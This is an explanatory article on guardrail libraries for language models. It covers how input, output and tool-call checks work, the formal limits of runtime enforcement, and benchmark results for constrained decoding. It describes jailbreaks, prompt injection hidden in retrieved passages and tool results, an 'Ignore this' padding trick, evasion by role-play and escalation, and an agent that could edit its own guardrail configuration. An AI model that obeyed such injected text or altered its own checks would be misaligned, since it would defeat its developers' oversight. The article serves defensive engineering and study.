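# How Reliably Guardrail Libraries Enforce Constraints on Language Models at Run Time

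## How a guardrail library works

A guardrail library is a software toolkit that checks a language model's inputs and outputs, and often the actions the model requests in other software, against rules the developer chooses. It then blocks, alters or logs whatever breaks a rule. For example, the developer of a support assistant for an online shop may want its replies never to contain card numbers or legal advice, and its refund requests always to be in a format the payment system can read, whatever a customer types. Well-known open-source examples are NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, Guardrails AI, and OpenAI Guardrails.

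Such toolkits are needed because of how language models produce text. For each next token (a word or a piece of one), the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program picks one, usually with some randomness, appends it and repeats. Training and the instructions a developer places before the conversation both change those probabilities, but neither normally reduces the probability of a forbidden sentence to zero. For example, instructing the model never to promise a refund makes that promise less likely but still possible. Even with the randomness turned off, a developer can't rule out a forbidden sentence, because the output still depends on the input and nobody can test every message that customers might send.

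A guardrail library therefore adds separate code outside the model. *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2024) defines a guardrail as an algorithm that takes in a set of objects, such as a model's input and output, and determines whether and how to act on them to reduce risk. It classes guardrails as black-box, post-hoc methods, which work on a finished model from the outside, so a library can wrap models from different suppliers. OpenAI's *Quickstart*, for instance, explains how to point OpenAI's toolkit at another company's model or one running on the developer's own machine.

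A constraint is a rule that the developer wants to hold, and a check tests for one constraint. NVIDIA calls a check a rail, Guardrails AI calls it a validator, and OpenAI calls it a guardrail. Each check returns a verdict, which is a pass, a violation, or an error if the check could not run. The action is what the library does next.

### One request, from question to answer

Suppose a customer writes to the shop's assistant that the kettle from order 48213 arrived broken, gives a full card number, and asks for a refund. The library can check this message before the model reads it. Developers commonly use this stage to mask personal data and to screen for unsafe content, topics outside the assistant's job, and jailbreaks (messages written to talk a model out of its rules), according to NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*. NVIDIA's older guide, *Guardrails Process*, explains that an input check can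 either reject the message, which stops all further processing, or alter it. Here the check replaces the card number with a placeholder and lets the rest through.

Some input checks run at the same time as the model. OpenAI has a preflight stage that runs before the model call and an input stage that runs in parallel with it. Masking a card number belongs in preflight, because otherwise the model would already have received the number. A jailbreak check can run alongside the call, which shortens the customer's wait. NeMo Guardrails has a similar option that starts generating an answer while the input checks run and discards it if one of them blocks the request. According to NVIDIA's *Engine Feature Support*, the library switches this option off whenever an input check rewrites text, because the model would otherwise be answering the original text.

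Next the application searches the shop's documents for its refund policy and adds the relevant passages to the prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The model processes these passages much as it does the customer's message, so they need checking too. The check might drop a passage about a different product or one containing planted instructions. Not every toolkit has a stage for this, but a developer can also send the passages to a check separately. Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails*, written for a platform that includes the NVIDIA toolkit, describes a service address that runs the checks without generating an answer, and suggests using it for retrieved documents and data from tools.

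The model then receives the masked message, the policy and a list of tools, which are functions in the shop's software that it may request. It outputs a tool call, a structured request to refund order 48213 by a certain amount. The application executes the call, so the library can run another check first, testing whether the function exists, whether the amount is a number within the limit, and whether the customer asked for anything like this. OpenAI's version for agents (programs in which a model calls tools over several steps) also checks for prompt injection, meaning instructions hidden in text that the model reads. It runs this check before and after each tool call to test whether the action still fits what the user wanted. The check afterwards matters because the tool's result is new text for the model to read, and it may contain hidden instructions too.

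NVIDIA's terms for this stage vary across its documentation. *Guardrail Types* puts tool calls under "execution rails", whereas *Engine Feature Support* uses that term only for a developer's own Python functions and has separate "tool rails" for the calls that the model requests.

After the refund goes through, the model writes its reply, and the output checks examine it for problems such as personal data or statements that the refund policy doesn't support. If the application streams the reply to the customer piece by piece, the timing of these checks becomes a separate problem.

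The action depends on what the developer configured. Since version 0.24.0, according to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*, a check in NeMo Guardrails can return an explicit decision to allow, block or transform the content. Guardrails AI's *Error and Remediation* has a longer menu. The library can

- record the violation and do nothing else;
- raise an exception, which interrupts the program until some other code handles it;
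- ask the model again, with a note on which criterion the answer failed;
- repair the text by a fixed procedure, and if the repaired text still fails, ask again;
- remove only the faulty field from structured data;
- return nothing at all.

Applications can handle the same check result in different ways. If a reply contains a stranger's phone number, one shop's application might remove the number, another might show an apology instead, and a third might show the number and log the violation. Guardrails AI recommends raising exceptions in more complex applications, because the surrounding program can then respond differently to different violations. OpenAI's toolkit also raises an exception for the application to catch when a violation triggers what OpenAI calls a tripwire. Toolkits also differ in whether they let content through when a check could not run.

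When several checks run at the same stage, their order can matter. In the agent framework from Pydantic, a software company, guards form a chain. If one guard replaces the text, later guards receive only the replacement, and if one blocks the text, the chain ends there. A developer who masks card numbers first therefore hides them from every later check. This protects privacy but interferes with any check that needs the numbers.

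### Kinds of check

The simplest checks look for a pattern. Guardrails AI's *The Guardrails Hub*, which listed 65 validators in June 2026, includes one that searches for banned words, including near matches, and another that searches for a given string. OpenAI's toolkit has a filter that compares web links with lists of allowed and blocked domains. These checks always return the same result for the same text, and a developer can read the rule to see why.

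Schema validation checks the model's output against a schema, which specifies the fields the data must have, their types and their permitted values. The shop's refund request, for example, might need an order number, an amount above zero and one of four reasons. The check parses the output and returns whatever doesn't fit. This is also repeatable, but it covers only form. For example, one validator on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, tests whether a web address is syntactically valid, but a valid address may still not lead to an existing page.

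Developers use machine learning to enforce rules about meaning. A trained classifier is a model, usually small, that has learned from labelled examples to score text for a property such as toxicity. The developer sets a threshold above which the score counts as a violation. Guardrails AI's *Validators* gives an example configuration for toxic language that uses a threshold of 0.5 and scores the text sentence by sentence. A lower threshold catches more toxic sentences but also flags more harmless ones, so choosing it is partly a policy decision.

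A model judge is a language model, prompted or specially trained, that takes a text and a rule as input and outputs whether the text breaks the rule. OpenAI's toolkit includes a custom check that works this way, with the rule written by the developer in ordinary language. Since version 0.24.0, NeMo Guardrails can run several "self-checks" in a row, each with its own prompt and choice of model. A model judge can apply, if imperfectly, rules such as "Do not give medical advice" that can't be written as a pattern or schema, and developers can change a rule by editing a sentence instead of collecting new training data.

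But the judge is also a language model, so everything above about probabilities applies to it. Dong and colleagues note that the reliability of Llama Guard, a judge from Meta, is not guaranteed, because its classifications depend on how the model understands the categories and how accurately it predicts. Even if the surrounding code responds strictly to every violation the judge reports, the judge's verdict is still an estimate.

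Some checks need information beyond the text being examined. A test for invented facts, for example, has to compare the reply with a source. OpenAI's test looks up stored documents, and one Guardrails AI package uses a model trained to predict whether one passage follows from another.

### The toolkits

NeMo Guardrails is an open-source Python package that NVIDIA launched in 2023. By early November 2026 it had reached version 0.24.1. It has more than 30 built-in rails and is the only one of the three toolkits with its own language for scripting conversations, called Colang. In NVIDIA's launch example, the developer names a type of message, in this case a greeting, and lists a few examples such as "Hi" and "Hello!". The developer then writes a flow, a script that sets how the assistant responds to that type of message. The shop could do the same for refund requests. According to Dong and colleagues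 (2024), the library converts an incoming message into a vector (a list of numbers that represents its meaning) and finds the stored examples closest to it. It then calls a language model up to three times, to identify the user's intention, choose the next step and write the reply. Checks that steer a conversation this way are called dialog rails.

Two engines can run a NeMo Guardrails configuration. LLMRails supports every type of rail. IORails is built for speed and calls input, output and tool checks directly, without Colang's conversation scripts, but it supports neither retrieval checks nor a developer's custom actions. According to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*, version 0.21.0 introduced IORails as an engine that developers had to switch on. By November 2026 NVIDIA recommended an entry point that uses IORails if it can run the whole configuration, and otherwise falls back to LLMRails and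 logs the reason. A single retrieval check, or a file in the newer Colang 2, is enough to cause the fallback. Developers can also require IORails, in which case a configuration it can't run produces an error. The toolkit's bundled server still ran LLMRails by default at that date, so the same configuration file may run on different engines in different deployments.

Guardrails AI is the name of both a company and its open-source library. The library's basic unit is the validator, which tests a value against one criterion and returns a pass or a fail. Developers combine validators into a Guard, which they place on the model's input or output. In 2026, with version 0.11.0, Guardrails AI moved its validators to PyPI as ordinary packages and scheduled its old registry and the servers that hosted validators' models to close on 6 August. On 9 September, the legal-AI company Harvey (2026) announced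 that it had acquired Guardrails AI and that the team would begin work on Harvey's own products. Harvey reported more than 250,000 downloads a month but gave no plan for the library's future.

OpenAI Guardrails replaces the client, the code an application uses to call a model. The developer lists the checks for the preflight, input and output stages in a configuration file, and the replacement client runs them on every call. In March 2026, OpenAI listed eight built-in checks, and the Python package was at version 0.2.1 under the permissive MIT licence. OpenAI labelled the package a "Preview", although *Guardrails*, the front page of its documentation, describes it as "production ready".

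Companies also offer checks as hosted services, such as Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, which run on the provider's machines. Guard models such as Llama Guard only classify text, so a library has to call them and act on the result. NeMo Guardrails can call Llama Guard, validators from Guardrails AI, or a hosted service from the security company F5, so knowing which library a product uses doesn't tell you much about what does the checking.

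### Training, prompts and sandboxes

Guardrail libraries are often used alongside three other safeguards: safety training, system prompts and sandboxes. Safety training adjusts the model's internal parameters, for example by rewarding answers that human raters prefer, which makes the model less likely to approve a dubious refund. A system prompt is text that the developer puts ahead of the conversation, such as "never refund more than 100 euros". It influences the model's output but does not guarantee compliance. In the refund example, a guardrail is code that checks the request after the model produces it and blocks it if the amount exceeds 100 euros. A sandbox restricts what a program can reach, regardless of the model's output. If the assistant's account has no permission to make large payments, a large refund fails even if no guardrail checks it.

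These safeguards work together, and NVIDIA presented its toolkit at launch as a complement to training. They also overlap, since a model judge is itself trained and prompted, and Dong and colleagues concede that there may be no clear division of duties between a model and its guardrail. A guardrail differs from the other safeguards because its verdict goes to a program, which can act on it whether or not the main model would have complied.

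How much protection the shop gets then depends on what the library checks and how dependably it checks it. The developer chooses what to check. OpenAI's toolkit, for example, accepts any combination of its three stages, and a configuration that examines only replies will never stop a bad refund request, however good its checks are. Adding a check on refunds can stop such requests, but the check is dependable only if it runs every time, judges correctly, and blocks the payment when it should.

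## What it means to enforce a constraint

A guardrail library enforces a constraint if content that breaks the constraint can't take effect. That requires four things every time: the content reaches the check, the check runs, it judges the content correctly, and its verdict changes what happens next. Suppose the shop's rule is that its assistant must never send out a card number. The rule can fail at any of these points:

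- Reach fails if the developer checks only chat replies and the model puts the number in an email that it sends with a tool.
- Running fails if the check depends on a classifier on another company's server, the server doesn't respond, and the library lets the reply through.
- Judgement fails if the check searches for sixteen digits and the reply spells the number out in words.
- Effect fails if the check returns a violation but the developer set the action to "log only" during testing and never changed it back.

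In each example, the other three conditions hold and the number still leaks. A more accurate classifier still misses emails it never receives, and checking every channel doesn't help if the application ignores the verdict.

To detect a violation, a check only has to reach the text, run, and judge it correctly. Logging the violation may help the developer fix the problem later, but it doesn't stop the current reply. A system prompt is only advice to the model, and so is a request to try again after a failed check. Asking again is part of enforcement only if the library also checks the new answer and blocks it if it fails.

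Whether a library enforces a rule depends on what would happen if the model produced output that broke it, so a record of compliance isn't enough to show enforcement. Suppose the rule forbids an assistant from sending card numbers. The assistant may go a whole year without sending one because no customer ever wrote anything that would prompt it to, and its record would look the same if the check had been off since launch.

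### Monitors that stop a program

Since the 1970s, security engineers have used the term reference monitor for a component that stands between a program and the resources it uses and decides whether to allow each access. The program must not be able to act without invoking the monitor or to tamper with it, and the monitor must be small and simple enough to verify. These requirements map fairly well onto the four conditions. Constant invocation covers reach and running, protection from tampering keeps the check running and its verdict effective, and verification gives people grounds to trust the check's judgement.

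A guardrail library doesn't meet these requirements automatically. It covers only the calls the developer routes through it. A model can't rewrite the library's code just by generating text, but an agent with permission to edit files might be able to change the library's configuration. A developer can read a pattern check in full, but nobody can verify a classifier by reading its parameters.

Even a perfect monitor can't enforce every rule. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) identifies which rules a monitor can enforce if it watches a program step by step and halts it when the next step would break the rule. Such a monitor can use only the steps so far, so it can't predict what the program will do later or compare this run with other possible runs. Schneider derived three restrictions from these limits.

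1. The rule must judge each run on its own.
2. If a partial run breaks the rule, no continuation can repair it. The program might stop at that very point, so the monitor can't wait for things to improve.
3. Every violation must show up after a finite number of steps.

Rules that meet all three are safety properties, which state that some bad thing never happens. In this theory, "safety" has nothing to do with whether the content is harmful. Schneider proved that a halting monitor can enforce only safety properties. One example of a safety property is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The monitor needs two states, "no file read yet" and "file read", and it halts the program if it tries to send a message in the second state. But the reach condition still applies, so the developer has to identify every way the program could send a message, including obscure ones, or the monitor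 will miss some.

A monitor that can only stop the program still cannot enforce some safety properties. For example, a rule that nobody waits more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource is a safety property, because the violation is complete once the time is up. But the monitor cannot prevent that violation, because time keeps passing after the program stops.

Schneider also gave the example of a shop where, after a customer pays, a monitor can prevent the seller's program from doing anything except deliver the service. The monitor can't make the program deliver, because the program can stop. A guardrail that blocks bad replies likewise can't produce a good one.

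### Monitors that edit

Guardrail libraries can remove or replace text as well as halt a program. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies monitors with similar powers, called edit automata, which can suppress an action the program attempts and insert an action on the program's behalf.

They require a monitor to be sound and transparent. It is sound if all the output it lets through obeys the rule, and transparent if it preserves runs that already obeyed the rule. The four conditions above are about soundness. A check that flags every long number as a card number may meet all four and still ruin the assistant by deleting order numbers, so it is not transparent.

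An edit automaton can be sound and transparent for some rules that a halting monitor can't enforce. It holds back the program's actions, lets the program continue as if they had happened, and releases them once the whole sequence is valid. Database transactions work in a similar way. A transfer between accounts is invalid while the money has left one account but not reached the other, so the database commits the transfer only when both steps are complete. Ligatti and colleagues call the rules that this method can enforce infinite renewal properties. Under such a rule, an endless run is valid exactly when it passes through infinitely many valid points. Every safety property is an infinite renewal property, and so are some properties that aren't safety properties.

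A guardrail library uses a simple version of this method when it holds the model's whole reply until the output checks finish. The method works only for actions that can wait. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor can't pretend to send an email and then wait for a reply before deciding whether the email should go out.

### Card numbers, late answers and misleading replies

"Never output a card number" is a safety property because once the last digit is output, nothing later can undo the violation. A monitor can prevent it by holding back the digits until it has tested them. The constraint is therefore enforceable in theory, and any failure to enforce it comes from one of the four conditions.

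A rule that the assistant must reveal nothing about the card number is slightly stricter but much harder to enforce. If somebody asks whether the number starts with a 4, the reply "yes" doesn't contain the card number. It leaks information only because the reply would have been different if the number started with another digit, which can't be seen from a single run. Security researchers call this information flow, and rules that restrict it fail Schneider's requirement that each run can be judged on its own. Schneider notes that monitors sold as restricting information flow actually enforce a different, stricter rule. In the shop, that rule could be that the model never receives card numbers, which the shop can enforce by masking them before the model call.

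"Always answer eventually" is not a safety property, and a monitor that can only halt the program cannot enforce it. However long the silence has lasted, an answer may still come, and halting would only prevent it. A monitor that can edit the program's actions can enforce some rules of this kind, but not all. Ligatti and colleagues consider a rule that a program must eventually close every resource it opens. An edit automaton can enforce this rule for one resource. With two or more, the program can keep opening one before it closes another, so there may never be a moment when everything is closed and the monitor can release the actions it is holding back. Customers' requests to a busy shop overlap in the same way.

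In practice, a developer would probably set a thirty-second deadline, after which the library sends a stock apology. This avoids the timing problem, because the library can send an apology even though it can't stop time from passing. But it replaces the original rule with a different one. The real answer might have come a second later, and the customer may not regard an apology as an answer.

"Never mislead" seems to be a safety property, because a misleading reply can't be unsent, but this depends on how much text the monitor judges at a time. If a reply says that refunds take three days and then corrects this to ten, the first sentence is misleading on its own, but the whole reply isn't. The monitor can avoid this problem by holding back the reply until it has judged the whole text. The harder problem is that both theories assume a program can compute whether a run obeys the rule, and nobody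 has such a program for misleading statements. Leaving out an exception to the refund policy, for instance, may mislead one customer but not another who already knows about it. The developer can enforce a narrower rule, such as requiring any refund period in a reply to appear in the policy document, but this catches only some misleading replies.

### Gates for irreversible actions

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) applies this theory to agents whose tool calls can't be undone. In Ray's model, a gate receives the history of actions that took effect, the agent's next proposed action, and the scores of any judges. It then allows the action, blocks it or substitutes another. Ray's example is an assistant that handles email and payments under three rules: no personal data to recipients who aren't on an approved list, no more than a fixed daily total to any one recipient, and no messages after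 the user revokes access. A program can test the last two exactly from the history, but the rule about personal data needs a judge, which can be wrong.

Ray's main theorem assumes that the judge makes no errors, so the gate gets correct answers to a fixed list of yes-or-no questions. Under that assumption, a gate can enforce a rule soundly and transparently if and only if the rule is a safety property and the gate has enough memory to recognise which histories are still acceptable. For the daily limit, this memory is a running total for each recipient.

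If the rule is a safety property, the gate can enforce it by blocking any action that would make the history unacceptable. If it isn't, there is an endless forbidden run that, after each step, could still continue in an acceptable way. A transparent gate must therefore allow each step, so it allows the entire forbidden run and isn't sound.

Irreversibility makes such a gate weaker than an edit automaton. For example, if every payment must eventually have a confirmation, an edit automaton can hold the payment until the confirmation arrives, but Ray's gate must decide immediately. If it allows the payment and no confirmation follows, the rule is broken. If it blocks the payment, it may block one that would have been confirmed. Being able to substitute actions doesn't let the gate enforce any additional rules.

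Ray also proves a limit on checking the rules themselves. If the rule language includes two counters that can go down as well as up, no program can always tell whether a set of rules will ever block anything. No tool can therefore reliably warn developers about rules that never fire. Such a tool is possible for a more restricted language whose counters only go up and are compared only with fixed limits. That language can still express spending caps and revoked access, so a shop could write most of its refund rules in it.

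### The price of an imperfect judge

When a judge can make mistakes, its threshold sets the tradeoff between missing violations and blocking good actions. Each miss rate has a lowest possible false-block rate, and the curve through these points is the judge's frontier.

Ray takes the frontier from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics. The best rule ranks actions by how many times more probable the available information would be if the action were a violation than if it were acceptable, then blocks from the top down. No combination of judges or extra code can do better with the same information. Doing better requires more information, such as whether an instruction came from the user or from a web page, and even that may not help at the miss rate the developer needs.

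Small miss rates add up over a long task. If an agent proposes n violations and the judge misses each one independently with probability m, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − (1 − m)ⁿ. With a miss rate of 1 per cent and 20 proposed violations, the chance is about 18 per cent.

A developer can choose the threshold using a sample of known violations, so that the expected share of unsafe tasks stays below a target. Ray proves that this works if the violations that occur in use resemble those in the sample. But the method can meet its target by blocking everything, and it did so for all 23 judges that Ray tested with a 5 per cent target, because the sample contained too few violations. The guarantee also no longer holds if an attacker can add text to what the judge reads.

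Blocking can also change what the agent does next. Ray describes two systems that have judges with the same frontier and behave identically while nothing is blocked. After a block, one agent proposes only acceptable actions, while the other may propose a new violation. The gate will have to block more in the second system, but a developer can't tell the two apart using records from before the gate was switched on. Ray then ran an agent on 389 tasks with and without a gate. On 34 tasks the attack succeeded only without the gate, and on 5 it succeeded only with it. So a developer who tests a judge on old logs doesn't know how the whole system will behave with the judge in place.

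### Predicting behaviour from text

A guard that must predict the consequences of text from the text alone has a harder task than a monitor that acts at the moment of a violation. Glukhov and colleagues argued in 2023 that censoring text by its meaning is undecidable, which means no program can give the right answer in every case.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) illustrates the difficulty of judging a program's safety by reading it. An AI assistant submits a program that searches the even numbers greater than 2 for one that isn't the sum of two primes, and opens a safe if it finds one. The program is harmless if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians have never settled. A gatekeeper who must approve or reject the program by reading it therefore can't tell whether it is safe. A monitor on the safe avoids this problem because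 it can let the program run and keep the safe shut.

Pérez-Acle proves more generally that for "never open the safe", watching a program run can catch every violation, but no method based on checkable evidence can clear every harmless program. For "always answer eventually", neither compliance nor violation can always be confirmed. A time limit makes these questions answerable in principle, but for some programs, a checker that is always right must take about as long as running the program to the limit, so the developer could just as well run it in a sandbox.

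### Vassilev's proof

In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025), a senior scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tries to prove that for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt will defeat them. He adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every mathematical truth. *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the article in May 2026.

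1. A policy divides prompts into acceptable and unacceptable ones. The guardrails act as a checker, a program that accepts a statement only if the statement is true and comes with a proof that the program can verify.
2. Prompts can be of any length, so there are infinitely many.
3. There are also infinitely many unacceptable prompts. If there were a longest one, an attacker could make it longer by putting a harmless request about the weather in front, followed by "Ignore this."
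4. Pick a number n, and consider the statement that every program that outputs a prompt x is longer than n bits. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true of infinitely many unacceptable prompts.
5. Now write a program that searches through unacceptable prompts and possible proofs, in order of length, and outputs the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof of this statement. Writing down n takes only about log₂ n bits, and the rest of the program has a fixed length. For large n, the program is therefore much shorter than n bits.
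6. If the program ever output a prompt, then a program shorter than n bits would have output it, and the statement would be false. But the checker accepts only true statements. So the search never ends, and the checker can't verify the statement for any of the prompts of which it is true.

Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, but this doesn't seem to follow from the earlier steps. The checker can't verify how long a program must be to output the prompt, but a guard can block the prompt without knowing that. For example, a filter can reject every message containing the word "bomb", however long such a program has to be. Step 5 also seems to assume a program that can pick out the unacceptable prompts, which is what the guardrails are supposed to do. The six steps establish a limit on what a checker can prove about prompts, but showing that some prompt gets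 past it would require a further argument.

A guard that blocks everything helps show what such an argument would have to include. It consists of a single rule, and no prompt defeats it, so the claim can't hold for every finite set of guardrails. The claim needs the premise that the guard lets acceptable prompts through. Vassilev's definition of alignment includes this premise, but none of the six steps uses it. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) has a cleaner formulation. It calls a guardrail sound if it blocks every dangerous program and complete if it blocks only dangerous ones, so the guard that blocks everything is sound but not complete. The paper proves that no algorithm can be both when the danger lies in what a program does.

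The other guard checks only whether the model's output is valid JSON, a common text format for structured data. JSON can be malformed in infinitely many ways, but a short parser can detect them all. If a correct parser checks every output and the application rejects whatever fails, no prompt can get malformed JSON through. So a rule can be enforced even when there are infinitely many ways to break it. But this guard can't enforce a ban on bomb-making instructions, because valid JSON can contain them. Rules about what text means or what a program will do are difficult to enforce, while a rule about form can avoid that difficulty.

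Vassilev gives a second version of the theorem for real models, which accept prompts only up to a maximum length. This makes the number of possible prompts finite, so a complete list of the unacceptable ones would in principle be a perfect guard. In practice nobody could compile that list because, as Vassilev notes, there are far too many possible prompts to test them all.

### How hard such prompts are to find

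If a prompt that defeats the guard exists, attackers might find it in an afternoon or fail to find it in a century. Vassilev's theorem doesn't establish how hard the prompt is to find, and its proof contains no method for finding it.

Pérez-Acle's simulations on 2.2 million random programs suggest that the obstruction arises mainly with programs designed to cause it. But designing one can be easy. Pérez-Acle starts with the code of a checker that never approves a dangerous program, and shows how to write a program of about the same length that opens the safe if the checker approves it and otherwise does nothing. The checker can never approve this program, so the program never opens the safe, which means the checker fails to clear a harmless program.

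Vassilev cites research in which prompt attacks on agents almost always succeeded, and explains how attackers exploit ambiguity with poems, role-play and gradual escalation. A request such as "Show me how people break encryption systems used by banks" could be about history, academic cryptography or an actual attack. These findings are a better reason than the theorem to expect a guard to fail in practice, and they would still hold if the theorem were wrong.

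Vassilev's practical advice doesn't depend on the theorem either. According to a NIST release from June 2026, he recommends that organisations employ red teams to find successful attacks before real attackers do, and that they keep updating the guardrails with the findings. An update can't make a guard complete, but it may block prompts that got past the old rules. The aim is to make new attacks require more resources than attackers have.

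He also recommends planning to limit the damage from attacks that succeed and to recover quickly. For the shop, this could mean setting a fixed cap in the payment system on one customer's total refunds. The cap would hold even if a message got past every judge.

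## Constraints on form: schemas and grammars

Rules about form, such as "every refund request must be valid JSON with these fields", are the ones developers can come closest to guaranteeing, because a parser can check them without error. Constrained decoding enforces such a rule during generation by blocking any token that would break it. Validation checks the finished output, and developers usually ask the model to try again if it fails.

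### Masking tokens one at a time

Suppose the shop's refund requests have two fields, an order number and a reason, and the schema permits only the reasons "broken" and "delayed". A valid request looks like this:

`{"order": 48213, "reason": "broken"}`

Before the model starts, the constrained decoding engine converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules describing every valid text. It then goes through four steps for each token.

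1. Track the state. The engine records where the text so far stands in the grammar. After `{"order": 482`, it is in the middle of an integer.
2. Mask the tokens. The engine sets the probability of every token that can't continue a valid text to zero. Another digit is fine, and so is the comma that ends the number. A letter isn't, and neither is a closing brace, because the reason is still missing.
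3. Renormalise. The engine divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again. If the model gave 60 per cent to "13", 20 per cent to the comma and 20 per cent to forbidden tokens, "13" now has 75 per cent and the comma 25.
4. Sample. The program picks one of the remaining tokens, and the engine updates its state.

*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) gives the new probability of an allowed token as P/Z, where P is its old probability and Z is the total old probability of all allowed tokens at that step. Forbidden tokens get a probability of zero.

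Step 2 tests whether the text can still become valid. In *GRID*, which describes an engine for database queries, Arjmandi (2026) points out that testing for complete validity would block every first token unless some valid text were only one token long. Completeness matters only when the engine decides whether to allow the token that stops generation.

Tokens don't correspond exactly to the parts of a grammar. One token might contain a comma, a quotation mark and the first letters of "reason", so the engine has to test whether all of it fits. Llama 3.1, a model from Meta, has about 128,000 tokens, and testing each of them from scratch at every step would be slow. Engines therefore do much of this testing in advance. Outlines, an open-source engine, turns the schema into a finite-state machine, where each state has its own set of allowed tokens. XGrammar, another open-source engine, adds a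 stack to track brackets nested to any depth.

If the masking engine is correct and the model finishes its reply, the reply fits the schema whatever the customer typed. A jailbreak can make the model favor a malformed reply, but masking sets the probability of any token that would break the schema to zero. Masking requires access to the token probabilities, so it has to happen in the software that runs the model, which for a hosted model is on the provider's servers. A guardrail library that receives only finished text has to check it afterwards.

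### Checking afterwards and asking again

If the finished text fails schema validation, the library can ask the model for another answer. Guardrails AI's *Validator OnFail Actions* explains that the new prompt includes the validator's error message and the developer sets the number of attempts with the `num_reasks` parameter. Guardrails AI also retries automatically if the model returns the wrong structure, waiting longer between successive requests, up to 60 seconds.

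How much retrying helps depends on whether the failures are independent. If each attempt fails 10 per cent of the time independently of the others, three attempts will all fail one time in a thousand. But a model that misreads a schema once will often misread it again. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, varied the randomness of small models' output and found that their formatting failures were stable. Retrying with an error message probably helps more than repeating the same request, because the message gives the model new information, but the retry can still fail.

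If the last retry also fails, the application enforces the schema only if it withholds the invalid answer, for example by raising an exception. Guardrails AI's page doesn't specify what the call returns then, but a developer can check by running a validator that always fails.

Validators can also skip rules. JSON Schema, the standard language for writing schemas, has a keyword called "format" for requirements such as "this string must be an email address". *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) notes that Python's `jsonschema` library doesn't check formats unless the developer turns those checks on.

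Despite these problems, retrying has done well in a direct comparison with constrained decoding. *Good-Enough Structured Generation* tested both methods on 9,558 real-world schemas. Feeding validation errors back to the model reached 95 per cent coverage, typically adding one to three seconds per schema, whereas popular constrained decoding engines covered as little as 50 per cent. Constrained decoding guarantees valid output only for the parts of a schema that the engine has implemented, and real schemas use many features that engines lack.

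### JSONSchemaBench

Geng and colleagues collected 9,558 schemas from public code repositories, server configuration files, function signatures for tool calls and several other sources. They tested late-2024 versions of four open-source engines (Guidance, llama.cpp, Outlines and XGrammar) and the structured output services of OpenAI and Google's Gemini. They excluded from the tests GitHub schemas with fewer than 10 fields as too easy and those with more than 500 as too hard.

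The benchmark uses these measures:

- Declared coverage is the share of schemas that the engine processes without rejecting them or crashing.
- Empirical coverage is the share of schemas for which the output in the experiment was valid.
- True coverage is the share of schemas for which the engine allows exactly the outputs that the schema allows, no more and no fewer.
- The compliance rate is empirical coverage divided by declared coverage. It estimates how far a developer can rely on the engine once it has accepted a schema.

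Developers need true coverage, but testing can't establish it because most schemas allow infinitely many outputs. Empirical coverage is a rough substitute. For the open-source engines, it is based on one output per schema from a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, with the randomness turned off. A schema therefore counts as covered if that output is valid, even if the engine would also have allowed an invalid one.

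The differences are largest on complex schemas. These are the results, in per cent, for 1,240 GitHub schemas with 100 to 500 fields:

| Engine | Declared coverage | Empirical coverage | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (model only) | 100 | 13 | 13 |
| Guidance | 60 | 41 | 69 |
| llama.cpp | 61 | 39 | 63 |
| XGrammar | 69 | 28 | 41 |
| Outlines | 47 | 3 | 6 |
| OpenAI | 9 | 9 | 100 |

XGrammar accepted the most schemas of any engine but produced valid output for only 41 per cent of them. OpenAI accepted fewer than one in ten, but the output was valid every time. OpenAI's service runs its own models, so its empirical coverage isn't directly comparable with that of the other engines. A developer whose schema OpenAI rejects gets an error immediately and can simplify the schema, whereas one using XGrammar might not learn of the problem until a malformed request reaches the payment system.

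An engine may also accept many more schemas than another but produce valid output for only a few more. Of 492 schemas from JSON Schema Store, a public collection, XGrammar accepted 76 per cent and Guidance 35 per cent, but XGrammar produced valid output for 33 per cent and Guidance for 30 per cent. Engines handle simple schemas much more reliably. On the function signatures, every engine had a compliance rate of at least 93 per cent, so the shop's two-field schema would probably work with any of them.

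A low compliance rate can reflect timeouts rather than invalid output. The experiment allowed 40 seconds to compile a schema and another 40 to generate output, and Outlines failed mainly because it ran out of time. A timeout is inconvenient, but the application can detect that it has no answer.

Geng and colleagues also tested the engines without a language model, so that a model's tendency to produce valid output couldn't hide gaps in an engine. They used the official JSON Schema Test Suite, which pairs schemas with examples of valid and invalid data. They fed each example to the engine token by token and recorded whether the mask would have allowed it. An engine is over-constrained if it blocks valid data and under-constrained if it allows invalid data.

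Of the suite's 43 usable categories, XGrammar had compilation errors in 3 but let invalid data through in 38. Guidance had compilation errors in 25 and let invalid data through in one. These figures count every category with at least one such failure, so they don't measure how often an engine fails. They do help explain XGrammar's results on the real schemas. XGrammar tended to accept a schema without enforcing all of its rules, relying on the model to follow the rest.

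Suppose the shop adds a refund amount to its schema, with a maximum of 100 euros, and the engine ignores maximums. A request for 5,000 euros passes because its fields and types are correct, and the developer gets no warning that the cap isn't enforced. Geng and colleagues consider it legitimate for an engine to leave rules to the model if this is disclosed. For a guardrail, disclosure is essential because the developer needs to know which rules to check some other way.

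Guidance did best overall, but the benchmark is published in the Guidance project's own code repository, so it matters whether other people get similar results.

### Later results

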